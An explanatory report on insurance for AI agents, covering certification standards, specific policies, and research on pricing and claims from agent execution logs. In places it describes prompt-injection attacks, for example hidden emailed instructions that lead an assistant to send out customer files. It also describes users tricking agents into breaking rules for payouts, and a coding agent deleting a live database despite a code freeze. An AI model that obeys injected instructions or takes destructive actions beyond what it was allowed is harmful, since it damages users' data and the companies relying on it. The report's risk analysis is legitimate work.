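Trout also argues that a premium can reduce harm even if it ignores precautions, because a premium that grows with a company's activity makes risky activity more expensive. But if the premium is based on revenue, a company that gives its AI agents ten times as much work pays the same unless its revenue changes. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to measure how much a company uses AI.

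Trout concedes the point about lawyers and adds that some have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, which then has to repair its defences without knowing how they failed. Besides strict liability, Trout proposes disclosure rules that make it harder to hide an incident.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* blames competition for most of what went wrong. Each insurer treated its claims data as a trade secret, although exceptions in American competition law allow insurers to pool such data. Major cyber insurers didn't set up a joint body to analyse their claims until 2021. Like Trout, many of the paper's authors have an interest in a larger market, because they work for insurers or brokers.

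Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists is a better precedent. As premiums rose, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect confidential claims files and study what had gone wrong. They turned the findings into guidelines, and doctors who followed them got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other advances in medicine must have contributed, but the project shows that insurers can learn from claims without handing evidence to the other side's lawyers.

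Both camps want governments to require more reporting of AI incidents, but they disagree about whether insurers would use the data well. Trout and colleagues say that the success in anaesthesia is not the default outcome, and cyber insurance gives little reason to expect that to change without outside pressure.

### Asking the same questions about an AI agent

Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness when insurers ask about AI agents. Suppose an insurer had asked Jason Lemkin whether he had protected his live database from Replit's coding agent. He could have truthfully mentioned the code freeze, but that was only an instruction to the agent. A separate database that the agent couldn't reach would have been real protection. The insurer would have to ask which of the two he had, and someone would have to check his answer.

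External scans will help insurers of AI agents less than they help cyber insurers. An agent's permissions are settings inside the company's accounts, so they aren't visible from the internet the way an old web server is. To check them, the insurer needs access from the customer or the agent provider.

With that access, some checks are simple. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, opens customer files and sends replies has all three. A criminal could email it hidden instructions to send the files out. An insurer could check the agent's settings for this combination, much as it can check a nuclear plant for a safety device.

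Agents also differ from computer networks in ways that should help insurers. Many of their failures are plain mistakes, with no attacker who changes tactics when a company improves its defences. Companies may be more willing to share data about mistakes, because an agent's error rate is less useful to criminals than a list of the company's security weaknesses. Most importantly, an insurer can measure how often an agent fails before any claims come in, for example by giving a coding agent a thousand tasks on a copy of a database and counting how often it deletes something.

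Test results go out of date quickly, though. A company can switch to a new model or give its agent new powers the day after a test, and the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. Some standards for AI agents require technical tests every quarter, whereas cyber insurers usually send a questionnaire once a year.

Most cyber cover comes in a separate policy, so an insurer can build a team that understands the risk. But losses from AI agents can fall under a company's general liability, professional liability or cyber policy, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to make it harder for insurers to develop expertise. Someone handling a claim over a chatbot's bad advice may never hear that a colleague is handling one over a deleted database, even if the same model caused both losses.

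## The first insurance policies for AI agents

A company that uses AI agents probably already has some insurance against their mistakes, but neither the company nor its insurer can say how much. Its existing policies may neither name AI losses nor exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. Under affirmative cover, the insurer explicitly agrees to pay for AI losses. Start-ups began selling separate affirmative policies for AI in 2025, as several large insurers were trying to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies.

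Suppose the voice agent that answers a furniture shop's phone tells 500 customers that they can return a sofa within 90 days, when the limit is 30. The customers complain, and settling with them costs the shop $400 each, or $200,000 in total.

### Silent cover

The shop could try to claim on several policies. Chubb, a large insurer, warns buyers that one AI incident may trigger cyber, crime, professional liability, media and general liability policies at once, and that wordings on AI vary considerably. The best fit is probably professional liability, also called errors and omissions, which pays when bad advice or service costs someone money. But the insurer could argue that a phone agent's answers aren't a professional service. No court has settled this for a standalone AI agent, according to InsureYourAgent (2026), an anonymous website about cover for agents. Insurers designed these policies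 for human error, according to a Lloyd's Market Association report described by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May.

Trout and colleagues think silent cover accounts for the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents. For the monitoring condition, this means an insurer may have a large retained share without knowing it, and so have no reason to look at the agent. They cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

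Insurers may also not notice the losses. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the insurance entrepreneur Rajiv Dattani cited an EY study in which large companies were losing about $1 million to AI and smaller ones thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Dattani thinks many companies write off the smaller losses without claiming. He expects a repeat of the early 2000s, when insurers and customers spent years in court over whether old policies covered computer failures. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, also warns that disputes over agents may already be forming.

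### Exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office. In January 2026 it issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising injury. Each insurer decides whether to add the forms, though Klaimee, a start-up that sells cover for AI agents, calls exclusion the default.

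The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion, for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. InsureYourAgent reports that the exclusion applies to any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI, including claims over poor AI governance or a company's statements about its AI. AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for AI claims, according to S&P Global.

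If the shop's policy has such an exclusion, the shop bears the whole $200,000 loss, so the insurer would gain nothing by asking how the agent answers questions about returns. The insurer does have a reason to look for AI use after a loss. For example, if an architect uses a chatbot to check a calculation and then makes an expensive mistake, the insurer might avoid paying under the Berkley wording if it can connect the mistake to the chatbot, much as Travelers avoided paying ICS because of ICS's answers about multi-factor authentication.

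A decent argument for exclusions is that an insurer that can't estimate a risk shouldn't charge all its customers for it, including those that don't use AI. Exclusions also remove moral hazard, at least for a business that can pay for the harm it causes. But a start-up with too few assets to pay damages won't become more careful, and after an exclusion its victims have no insurer to pay them. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary but say they leave businesses "to fend for themselves when they most need support".

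Francis-Pike and colleagues write that some insurers are considering a middle course, in which cover depends on how well a company governs its AI. The insurer would still bear some of the loss and would have the company's governance to inspect.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, announced a first-of-its-kind insurance policy for them. It said companies could now insure the agents and their actions "just like any other employee". The policy depends on a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Dattani founded AIUC with Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Brandon Wang, who had previously started an underwriting business. Insurance Journal reported that Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit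 that tests AI models.

AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of them, such as keeping logs of what the agent does and telling people they are talking to an AI. Kvist said the standard often requires companies to disclose what they do without specifying exactly what they should do, since a hospital and a retailer can tolerate different risks. This is sensible, but it means two certified agents may not be equally safe.

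The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes how a company gets the certificate. AIUC's team first finds where the company falls short and helps fix the problems. AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of simulated requests, some designed to make it invent facts or leak data, and others designed to hide malicious instructions in what it reads (prompt injection). Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, one of these auditors, says the auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which is much more than most cyber insurers check.

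ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, its true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.7%, at a 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for questions about furniture returns, but 417 tests might not reveal a rare mistake that costs millions of dollars.

The most encouraging evidence about prevention comes from Kvist, who told the podcast that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of testing. He said AIUC often sees those rates fall by 90% after the company adds safeguards, such as filters that check the agent's answers against reliable documents. A 25% success rate would then drop to about 2.5%. If these results hold up in real use, the certification process prevents harm before any insurer has paid a claim.

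But this is AIUC's own account of its results, and attackers adapt. The podcast's host, who invests in AIUC, raised a study in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that no amount of testing makes a system unbreakable, and that AIUC stops when more testing would no longer be worth the cost to customers. The improvement is more likely to last for plain mistakes, such as giving the wrong returns policy, because attackers matter less there.

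### What the policy pays for

AIUC's policy with ElevenLabs covers financial loss from false statements, data leaks and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC's clients buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. ElevenLabs' example is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information.

ElevenLabs announced the policy without naming the insurer or publishing the limit, deductible or exclusions. So outsiders can't calculate how much of the risk the insurer keeps or tell who would pay the rest of a large loss. TBPN Digest says only that traditional insurers hold the risk. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that Beazley is one of AIUC's insurance partners, but this doesn't establish that Beazley insures ElevenLabs.

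It also matters whose loss the policy covers. If ElevenLabs, the agent provider, has liability insurance, the insurer pays what ElevenLabs owes the furniture shop, which is the deployer. Suppose the shop pays its provider $1,000 a month and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year of fees. The provider owes the shop at most $12,000, so its insurer pays no more than that toward the $200,000 loss, however high the policy's limit is. This insurance would help deployers only if providers used it to offer them higher caps.

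The shop could instead buy its own policy, but then its agent might need a certificate. ElevenLabs says that agents on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer got an agent for property inquiries certified in four weeks. The remaining work presumably covers what each deployer adds, such as instructions and documents, which could easily be the source of a wrong returns policy. AIUC is also experimenting with certificates for single deployments, so that a bank, for example, can have a voice agent tested with the bank's own policies.

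### Retesting

A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents. A deployer could therefore connect its agent to a payment system in January without anyone testing the agent until March.

Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, such as a deadline for fixing it. An insurer's right to suspend cover would be a strong incentive to fix the agent, but ElevenLabs hasn't said whether its insurer has that right.

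Certification has since been extended to coding agents, the kind that deleted Jason Lemkin's database. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate, which came with Lloyd's underwriting, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

### Other ways to insure an agent

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells a product called aiSure that backs an AI vendor's promise about performance. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its agent answers 98% of questions correctly, and Munich Re would compensate the vendor's customers if the agent fell below that. Munich Re has to assess the AI's accuracy before it agrees, and someone has to keep measuring it afterwards to know whether payment is due. Because payment depends on measured accuracy, the parties don't have to argue about negligence. But guaranteeing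 an average does little to protect customers against a single disaster. A coding agent that completes 999 tasks and deletes a database on the thousandth has a success rate of 99.9%, so it would still meet a 98% guarantee.

Armilla, a Canadian start-up, sells liability insurance that pays damages and legal fees when someone sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool, according to Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). Several insurers at Lloyd's carry the risk. Armilla has raised its limit to $25 million, and each policy includes an evaluation of the AI system and risk reports. The policy would help the furniture shop if customers sued. But someone in Lemkin's position, whose own agent deletes his data, couldn't make a claim because nobody is suing him.

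Chaucer, one of the insurers behind Armilla, also sells cyber insurance. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* explains that the cyber policy covers up to $10 million for break-ins and outages, while the Armilla policy covers liability for AI. A prompt injection attack that makes an agent email customer files to a criminal could plausibly fall under either. Having the same insurer behind both policies should make it harder to reject a claim under one by pointing to the other.

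HSB, which belongs to Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. According to the anonymous website AgentInsured (2026), it covers injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by AI. Other insurers have used form CG 40 47 to remove these losses from their general liability policies. The HSB policy would not pay for the sofas, because the customers lost only money. HSB began in 1866 by inspecting steam boilers as well as insuring them, but a small firm's premium won't pay for an engineer to inspect its AI.

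Testudo relies on a database of lawsuits, regulatory problems and incidents that involve AI. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Insurance Times that this avoids the "invasive integration approach" of competitors, since Testudo can quote a price the same day without connecting to a customer's systems. This is more convenient for the customer, and the database should help Testudo tell which industries and uses of AI attract lawsuits. But Testudo can't tell from the database whether a particular shop's agent knows the returns policy, so two shops in the same industry might pay the same price for insurance even if their agents are very different.

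| Policy | Would it cover the shop's $200,000? | Checks before cover starts | Checks during the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 policy, bought by the shop | Probably, but the limit and exclusions matter | Safeguards, code and simulated attacks | Simulated attacks every three months |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Only if errors exceed the guaranteed rate | The AI's accuracy | Whether it stays that accurate |
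| Armilla | Yes, if the customers sue and the loss is within the limit | An evaluation of the AI system | Risk reports |
| HSB | No | Probably few | Probably few |
| Testudo | Perhaps, if the customers sue | Lawsuits and incidents elsewhere | Probably the same |

AIUC's policy seems to give the insurer the best view of the agent, and Testudo's the worst. Customers may still prefer Testudo, just as many cyber insurance customers preferred a quick assessment.

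### From questionnaires to continuous assessment

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the fullest account of how insurers could do better. Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters should use test scores instead of waiting to learn from claims, because AI agents will have changed by the time the claims data comes in.

Suppose an underwriter tests a shop's agent on 10,000 realistic refund requests in a copy of the shop's systems, and the agent wrongly grants 5 of them at an average cost of $400. The expected loss is 20 cents per request. A shop with 100,000 requests a year should expect to lose about $20,000 a year, and the insurer can set a premium somewhat above that. If a spending limit reduced the wrong refunds from 5 to 2, the expected loss would fall to $8,000, and the insurer could offer a discount for the limit. Cyber insurers have mostly not been able to price policies this way.

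The results of simulated attacks are harder to turn into a price. If 2.5% of prompt injection attacks succeed, an agent that faces 40 attacks a year will suffer about one successful attack, and an agent that faces 4,000 will suffer about 100. Testing can measure the success rate, but the underwriter needs a separate estimate of the number of attacks, and criminals will attack more often if attacks are profitable. Dattani has said that insurers can put the results of simulated attacks "straight into a pricing model", which understates this difficulty.

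Trout and colleagues want insurers to require regular tests after the policy begins and help customers fix any problems found. In their proposal, insurers would first rely on rapid audits and frequently updated standards, and later get information directly from cloud companies and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A model developer can see how much a customer uses its models, so an insurer could charge by use. The developer may also be able to see whether the customer has kept certain safeguards switched on.

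Three developers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so an insurer would need only a few such partnerships. But those three would have strong bargaining power, and a developer may not want to help an insurer that could later claim against it. Customers may object too, since the records could contain confidential conversations. The developer also can't see everything. It might see the agent's command to delete some files but not know whether they were a test copy or the only copy. Some start-ups plan to measure agents themselves. Harbor, for example, pairs real-time measurement of an agent's risk with insurance, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*.

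Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, which would make it harder for lawyers to keep the causes out of written records. They also want regulators to consider telling insurers to end silent cover by a fixed date, so that every policy explicitly covers or excludes AI agents. That would make the risk visible, but many insurers could exclude agents if they haven't learned to price them by then.

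Even the affirmative cover they propose would have a large gap for now. They advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model developer, because one such failure could affect thousands of customers at once.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid for their own ratings, which contributed to inflated ratings. Agent developers likewise pay for their AIUC certificates.

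The developer also chooses its auditor, and auditors that want repeat business have a reason to make audits quick and easy. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. A developer could get a certificate for a version that only answers questions and then sell customers one that also issues refunds. Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence that someone has tested the agent, but advises buyers to check exactly what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

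AIUC responds that it loses money if it certifies bad agents. It is a managing general agent, a company that designs policies and chooses customers on behalf of insurers. Dattani said in the November 2025 interview that AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' profit from the policies, so after large losses "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist contrasted this with the rating agency Moody's, which had only its reputation at stake in 2008. He added that insurers would stop working with AIUC if losses were high.

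This incentive is real but may be too small. Kvist agreed that certification costs roughly five or six figures. Suppose AIUC charges a doubtful applicant $100,000 and receives 20% of the insurer's profit on the policies, and that insuring the applicant's agent would reduce that profit by $200,000. Certifying the agent would cost AIUC $40,000 in lost profit share but earn it $100,000 in fees, leaving AIUC $60,000 better off and the insurer $160,000 worse off. Fear of losing its insurers could outweigh that gain, but probably only after several years of claims have shown which certificates were undeserved.

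AIUC also has less at stake when a certified company doesn't buy insurance. Mindgard describes the certificate and the insurance as separate products, although Stan reports that Lovable got the two together. If a certified but uninsured agent harms someone, AIUC loses only some of its reputation, which is the position Moody's was in.

Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 when faulty electrical equipment was burning down houses. It wrote safety standards, tested products against them and put its mark on those that passed. Kvist argues that it succeeded because insurers had data on what was going wrong and a direct interest in preventing it.

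The comparison with Underwriters Laboratories supports AIUC's general idea better than its present structure. Insurers paid to set up the laboratory, and they wanted strict tests because they also paid for fires. AIUC is a venture-backed start-up that earns fees from the companies it tests, and its insurers have few claims to learn from. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for tests too, so fees alone don't make a certificate worthless. But a test of an agent can go out of date faster than a test of a lamp, because the agent's developer can replace its model overnight, while lamps leave the factory much the same as the one tested.

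One advantage of having the same company do all these jobs is that if an agent loses money in a new way, AIUC can add a test for it at the next quarterly update. A separate tester that the insurer chose and paid would keep most of this benefit and remove much of the conflict of interest.

AIUC is also prominent in research on the subject. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, four of whom work at AIUC, including Trout, the corresponding author. The others include people from Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all of them endorse every claim. The report suggests that insurers might make certain standards a minimum requirement for cover, and that governments should recognise effective private standards in their guidance or purchasing rules. Either change could be very profitable for AIUC, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard. But the report also calls for a shared incident database, which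 would help AIUC's competitors.

Kvist has predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents (Fortune, 2025). That is about 30 times what companies now spend on cyber insurance. His company, AIUC, had raised $40 million from investors by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

Most public information about these policies comes from launch announcements, which don't show whether an insurer will pay a difficult claim. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, according to TBPN Digest. If AIUC published how many applicants fail certification and how often certified agents lead to claims, buyers could compare certified agents with others and judge what the certificate is worth.

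## Pricing and claims based on an agent's record of actions

An insurer that tests an agent every three months learns little about what the agent does between tests. It could learn much more from the agent's execution trace, a log of the tools the agent used during a task, the permissions it had and the results it got. In 2026, researchers published several designs for setting premiums or paying claims based on such logs. The evidence for these designs comes from simulations, benchmark tasks and prototypes, not from paying customers.

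### Scoring a task

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer can't set one sensible price for a coding agent as a product, because the same agent might correct a typo for one customer and change payment records for another. They therefore price each task separately, using the customer's assets, the type of task and the execution trace. They call this trace-economic underwriting.

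Fixed rules give every step in the trace a score. The most important part of the score is how hard the step would be to undo.

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading a file | 0 |
| Editing a file that has saved earlier versions | 0.1 |
| Deleting something that has a backup | 0.7 |
| Sending an email | 0.8 |
| Completing a payment | 0.9 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1 |

The rules multiply this number by a weighted sum of four others: the action's reach (how many files, records or people it could affect), the agent's uncertainty, the timing of the step, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. Reading therefore scores zero, no matter how many files the agent reads.

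In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent fixes how a program handles dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of the ten steps in the trace, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Editing the program scores 0.08. Updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.62, which is 0.9 for irreversibility times 0.69 for the other four factors.

The overall score *R* weights the average step (0.07) at 60% and the worst step (0.62) at 40%, so *R* is 0.29. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*)) converts this into a 22% chance of failure. Before the database update, the estimate was 6%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

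These scores are rough. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the method gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs scored 67.6%. Xu and colleagues prefer the slightly weaker method because a customer can see how it works and dispute the result. This is a good reason, but the rules first need to be made consistent, because the paper's algorithm gives later steps a higher timing score while its scoring guide gives more weight to earlier ones.

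### The premium

The basic premium is

*P* = (1 + *θ*)*E*[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅

*E*[*L*] is the expected claim, and CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses *θ* to cover its costs and profit, and *λ* to pay for the money it must keep available for very bad outcomes.

Suppose a task has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss and otherwise causes none, and the policy covers the whole loss. The expected claim is $500, and the average in the worst 5% of cases is $10,000. If *θ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.05, the premium is $600 + $500 = $1,100. A task with a 50% chance of causing a $1,000 loss has the same expected claim, but its premium is $650 because the insurer needs to hold much less in reserve.

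An insurer might need a much higher *λ* to stay in business. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of portfolios when *λ* was 0.3, and in 79.8% when it was 1. But with *λ* at 1, the premium for the $10,000 risk would be $10,600, and nobody would buy a policy that cost more than they could lose. The insurer would need another way to survive bad years, such as reinsurance or a lower limit on what it pays.

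### Accurate prices don't prevent losses

Xu and colleagues compared their method with a flat price for each product, using 25,000 simulated tasks. Their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, which would have led to severe adverse selection.

Better prices let the insurer charge the right customers for the worst losses but did not reduce those losses. Losses fell only when a high score triggered an intervention, such as a human review, before the agent took an irreversible step.

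Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 traces from real coding agents. Intervening in 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler policy of intervening whenever an agent tried to delete something, change a database or move money affected 25.7% of tasks and reduced that loss only to $5,018.

In the $10,000 example, suppose an $80 review would halve the chance of a loss. The expected claim falls to $250, the average in the worst 5% of cases falls to $5,000, and the premium falls to $550. The customer pays $630 for the review and the insurance, instead of $1,100 for insurance alone, and the expected harm falls by half.

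The rule for intervening is the monitoring condition applied to one task. The rule can still exclude worthwhile reviews, because a claim is usually smaller than the harm. Suppose the possible loss is $4,000 and the policy has a $2,000 deductible. An $80 review that halves a 5% risk of that loss is worthwhile, because it prevents $100 of expected harm. But it saves the insurer and the customer only $50 each, so neither would pay for it alone.

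The evidence that intervention beats pricing is stronger than the evidence for the dollar amounts. In the simulation, the researchers generated each trace from the agent's hidden chance of failure, so the trace was bound to be informative. The coding traces came from real agents, but the researchers assigned the losses using their own rules, and nobody reviewed the risky steps. The 72% reduction therefore depends on an assumption about how much harm a review prevents.

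An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but was checking labels that someone had already filled in. The audit found the explanation for the loss fully justified in only 53.7% of cases and partly justified in the rest.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) combines pricing and intervention in one system. The system prices each action before the agent carries it out and deducts the price from a fixed reserve. With $1,000 in reserve, for example, an agent could take an action priced at $600 but not a second one priced at $500. The system would replace the second action with a safer one, such as recording a proposed deletion without deleting anything or drafting a large refund for a person to approve.

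Chen tried this with three AI models on a live test database. A small reserve prevented all losses, but an agent with a small reserve isn't allowed to do much. The models differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after a refusal, which is more useful for insurers to know.

### Why a general agent has no price

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can properly price an agent only if the agent has a defined role, with one type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable work. One such role would be reading orders and issuing refunds of up to $200.

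Part of the argument is statistical. The number of past tasks an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features in the trace that might affect the loss. If 10,000 past tasks are enough for a role with 50 such features, a role with 500 would need about 100,000. An unrestricted agent has no fixed list of features, so the insurer can't say how many past tasks would be enough.

An insurer could compress all that variety into a few numbers, as machine learning often does. Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may still be possible this way, but they argue that such a prediction makes a poor basis for a contract, because a claims adjuster couldn't explain why a task belonged in one price band rather than another, and the customer wouldn't know which activities the policy covered.

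Even for a narrow role, the mathematics assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. That assumption may fail when the provider installs a new model, so Xu and colleagues want insurers to reassess the risk after a major upgrade.

Requiring a defined role would exclude general-purpose personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots. For business agents, this requirement might prevent more losses than the price does. An insurer that covered Jason Lemkin's coding agent only for developing test software could have required him to keep it away from the live database.

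### A claim from promise to payout

Hua and colleagues designed a way to pay claims without estimating the customer's loss. In their system, verifiable agent insurance, the provider makes specific promises about its agent and pays a fixed sum if the trace shows that the agent broke one. The provider, rather than an insurer, funds these payments by depositing its own money in a smart contract. A smart contract is a program that pays out under fixed rules and runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together.

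Suppose a provider promises that its email assistant will write only to people on an approved list.

1. The provider registers the promise and the list, sets a payout of 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and deposits 1 ether. It can't change the promise afterwards without registering a new one.
2. Software inside the agent's system logs every email. After each entry, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters an earlier entry. It also puts fingerprints on the blockchain at regular intervals.
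3. The user notices an email to a stranger and files a challenge, along with a deposit.
4. The provider has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins.
5. The verifier runs a program that compares the recipients with the list. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the 0.1 ether and gets the deposit back. Otherwise the provider receives the deposit.

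Hua and colleagues filed 16 test challenges on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from the log before putting the log's fingerprint on the blockchain. Of those two, the user won only the challenge in which they had kept a signed fingerprint. Recording added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and cost less than one cent per session, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

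The main advantage of this design is that the provider bears the whole payout and can also repair the agent. When an insurer pays the claim instead, the provider's liability cap usually limits how much the insurer can recover from the provider.

But the payout has little to do with the loss. The user gets 0.1 ether whether the stranger received a lunch invitation or a list of customers. Hua and colleagues criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps for the same weakness. The deposit also covers only ten payouts, so an eleventh user would have to wait for more money.

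### What a program can check

The verifier's program can only enforce rules it can check against the log. Hua and colleagues measured how often this was enough on three benchmarks. They also changed two of the test systems to log more information in a fixed format, such as the user's approval of a particular action.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary logs | Caught with better logs |
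|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection attacks) | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (airline and shop customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The combined figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where a list of approved recipients is enough to catch most attacks. Customer service is closer to what many businesses use agents for, and there the system missed most violations until the logs improved. The program can't reliably interpret ordinary language, such as a customer typing "yes, cancel it". Hua and colleagues got better results by giving the agent a tool that asks for approval and records the answer.

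Even the better logs didn't help detect many of the false or unsupported statements. In 81 of the customer service runs, catching the violation would have required working out whether the agent's statement was based on what the customer had said or on information from the agent's tools. The Air Canada chatbot and the furniture shop's agent made similar mistakes.

The system can also miss what happens inside a general-purpose tool. If an agent runs a typed command on a computer, the log records the command but not necessarily which files the command deleted. The provider could promise to get the user's approval for the exact command, but many users would approve a command they didn't understand.

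The program wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of the runs that had none, and in 7.4% of them with the better logs. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address. The program flagged the email because the address wasn't on the approved list.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the program's flags would be wrong, because violations should be much rarer than in these tests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 sessions contain one. At the measured rates, the program would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 73 of the other 990. About nine in ten flagged sessions would contain no violation, and those users could collect compensation too. A provider could avoid this by making narrower promises, but it would then owe nothing for many real mistakes.

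### Breaking the agent for money

A guaranteed payout gives users a reason to make the agent misbehave. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever the user tells it. The payout rewards people for finding weaknesses, much as software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

The payouts could get expensive, though, because users could trick the agent to collect them. If a payout were worth $300 and a user could trick the agent once in every 50 sessions, the user would make an average of $6 per session. The deposit wouldn't discourage this, because the user would file a challenge only after the trick had worked. The system allows one payout for each promise in each session, but the user could start another session.

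The provider can cheat as well. If it knows how to make its agent break a promise, it can pose as a user, trigger the violation and collect its own deposit before real victims file their claims. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone can see an empty reserve, so the provider could do this only once before losing its reputation. That loss may not deter a start-up that is about to close.

Xu and colleagues take the opposite approach to manipulation. They would exclude losses from prompt injection by a third party, unless the customer followed specified safeguards. This protects the insurer and encourages customers to use the safeguards, but it can leave a careless customer's victims without compensation.

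Insurance based on reports about an agent also gives the company that runs it a reason to lie. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the company chooses what to deploy and what to report in order to pay less. It also warns that a contract nobody can cheat doesn't make the agent safe, because an honestly described agent can still be tricked by an attacker.

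### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

A deposit from the provider is less useful when a job puts a lot of the user's own money at risk. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard for such jobs. It adds an underwriter, a company that assesses the job and agrees to cover part of the loss.

In their example, a user pays an agent $2 to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. A third party holds the $2 fee in escrow until someone has checked the result. The agent needs the $10 before there is a result to check, so escrow can't protect that money. The underwriter charges the user a 20-cent premium and requires the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral.

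If the bank's receipt shows that the exchange succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If the agent loses the $10 and the policy covers the full amount, $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. The user also gets the fee back. At this price, the underwriter makes money only if fewer than about 2.2% of such jobs fail.

If the provider refuses to put up collateral, the user can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.

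The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs in which agents lost the user's money 15% of the time on average. Users bought cover when it cost less than the loss they expected. Providers became more likely to refuse as the underwriter demanded more collateral.

When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, 44.6% of users chose cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. When it doubled the price, only 12.6% chose cover and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter made money at every tested mark-up of 10% or more.

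The fall in users' losses does not include the premiums they paid. Much of the fall therefore comes from money that users paid in advance or that providers lost as collateral.

The number of failed jobs also fell, by 12% to 23%, because some providers refused to put up collateral and their users then cancelled. Very few of these simulated agents failed more than half the time, so most of the cancelled jobs would probably have gone well. A real provider might improve its agent to avoid losing collateral, but the simulation can't test this because each agent's chance of failing was fixed.

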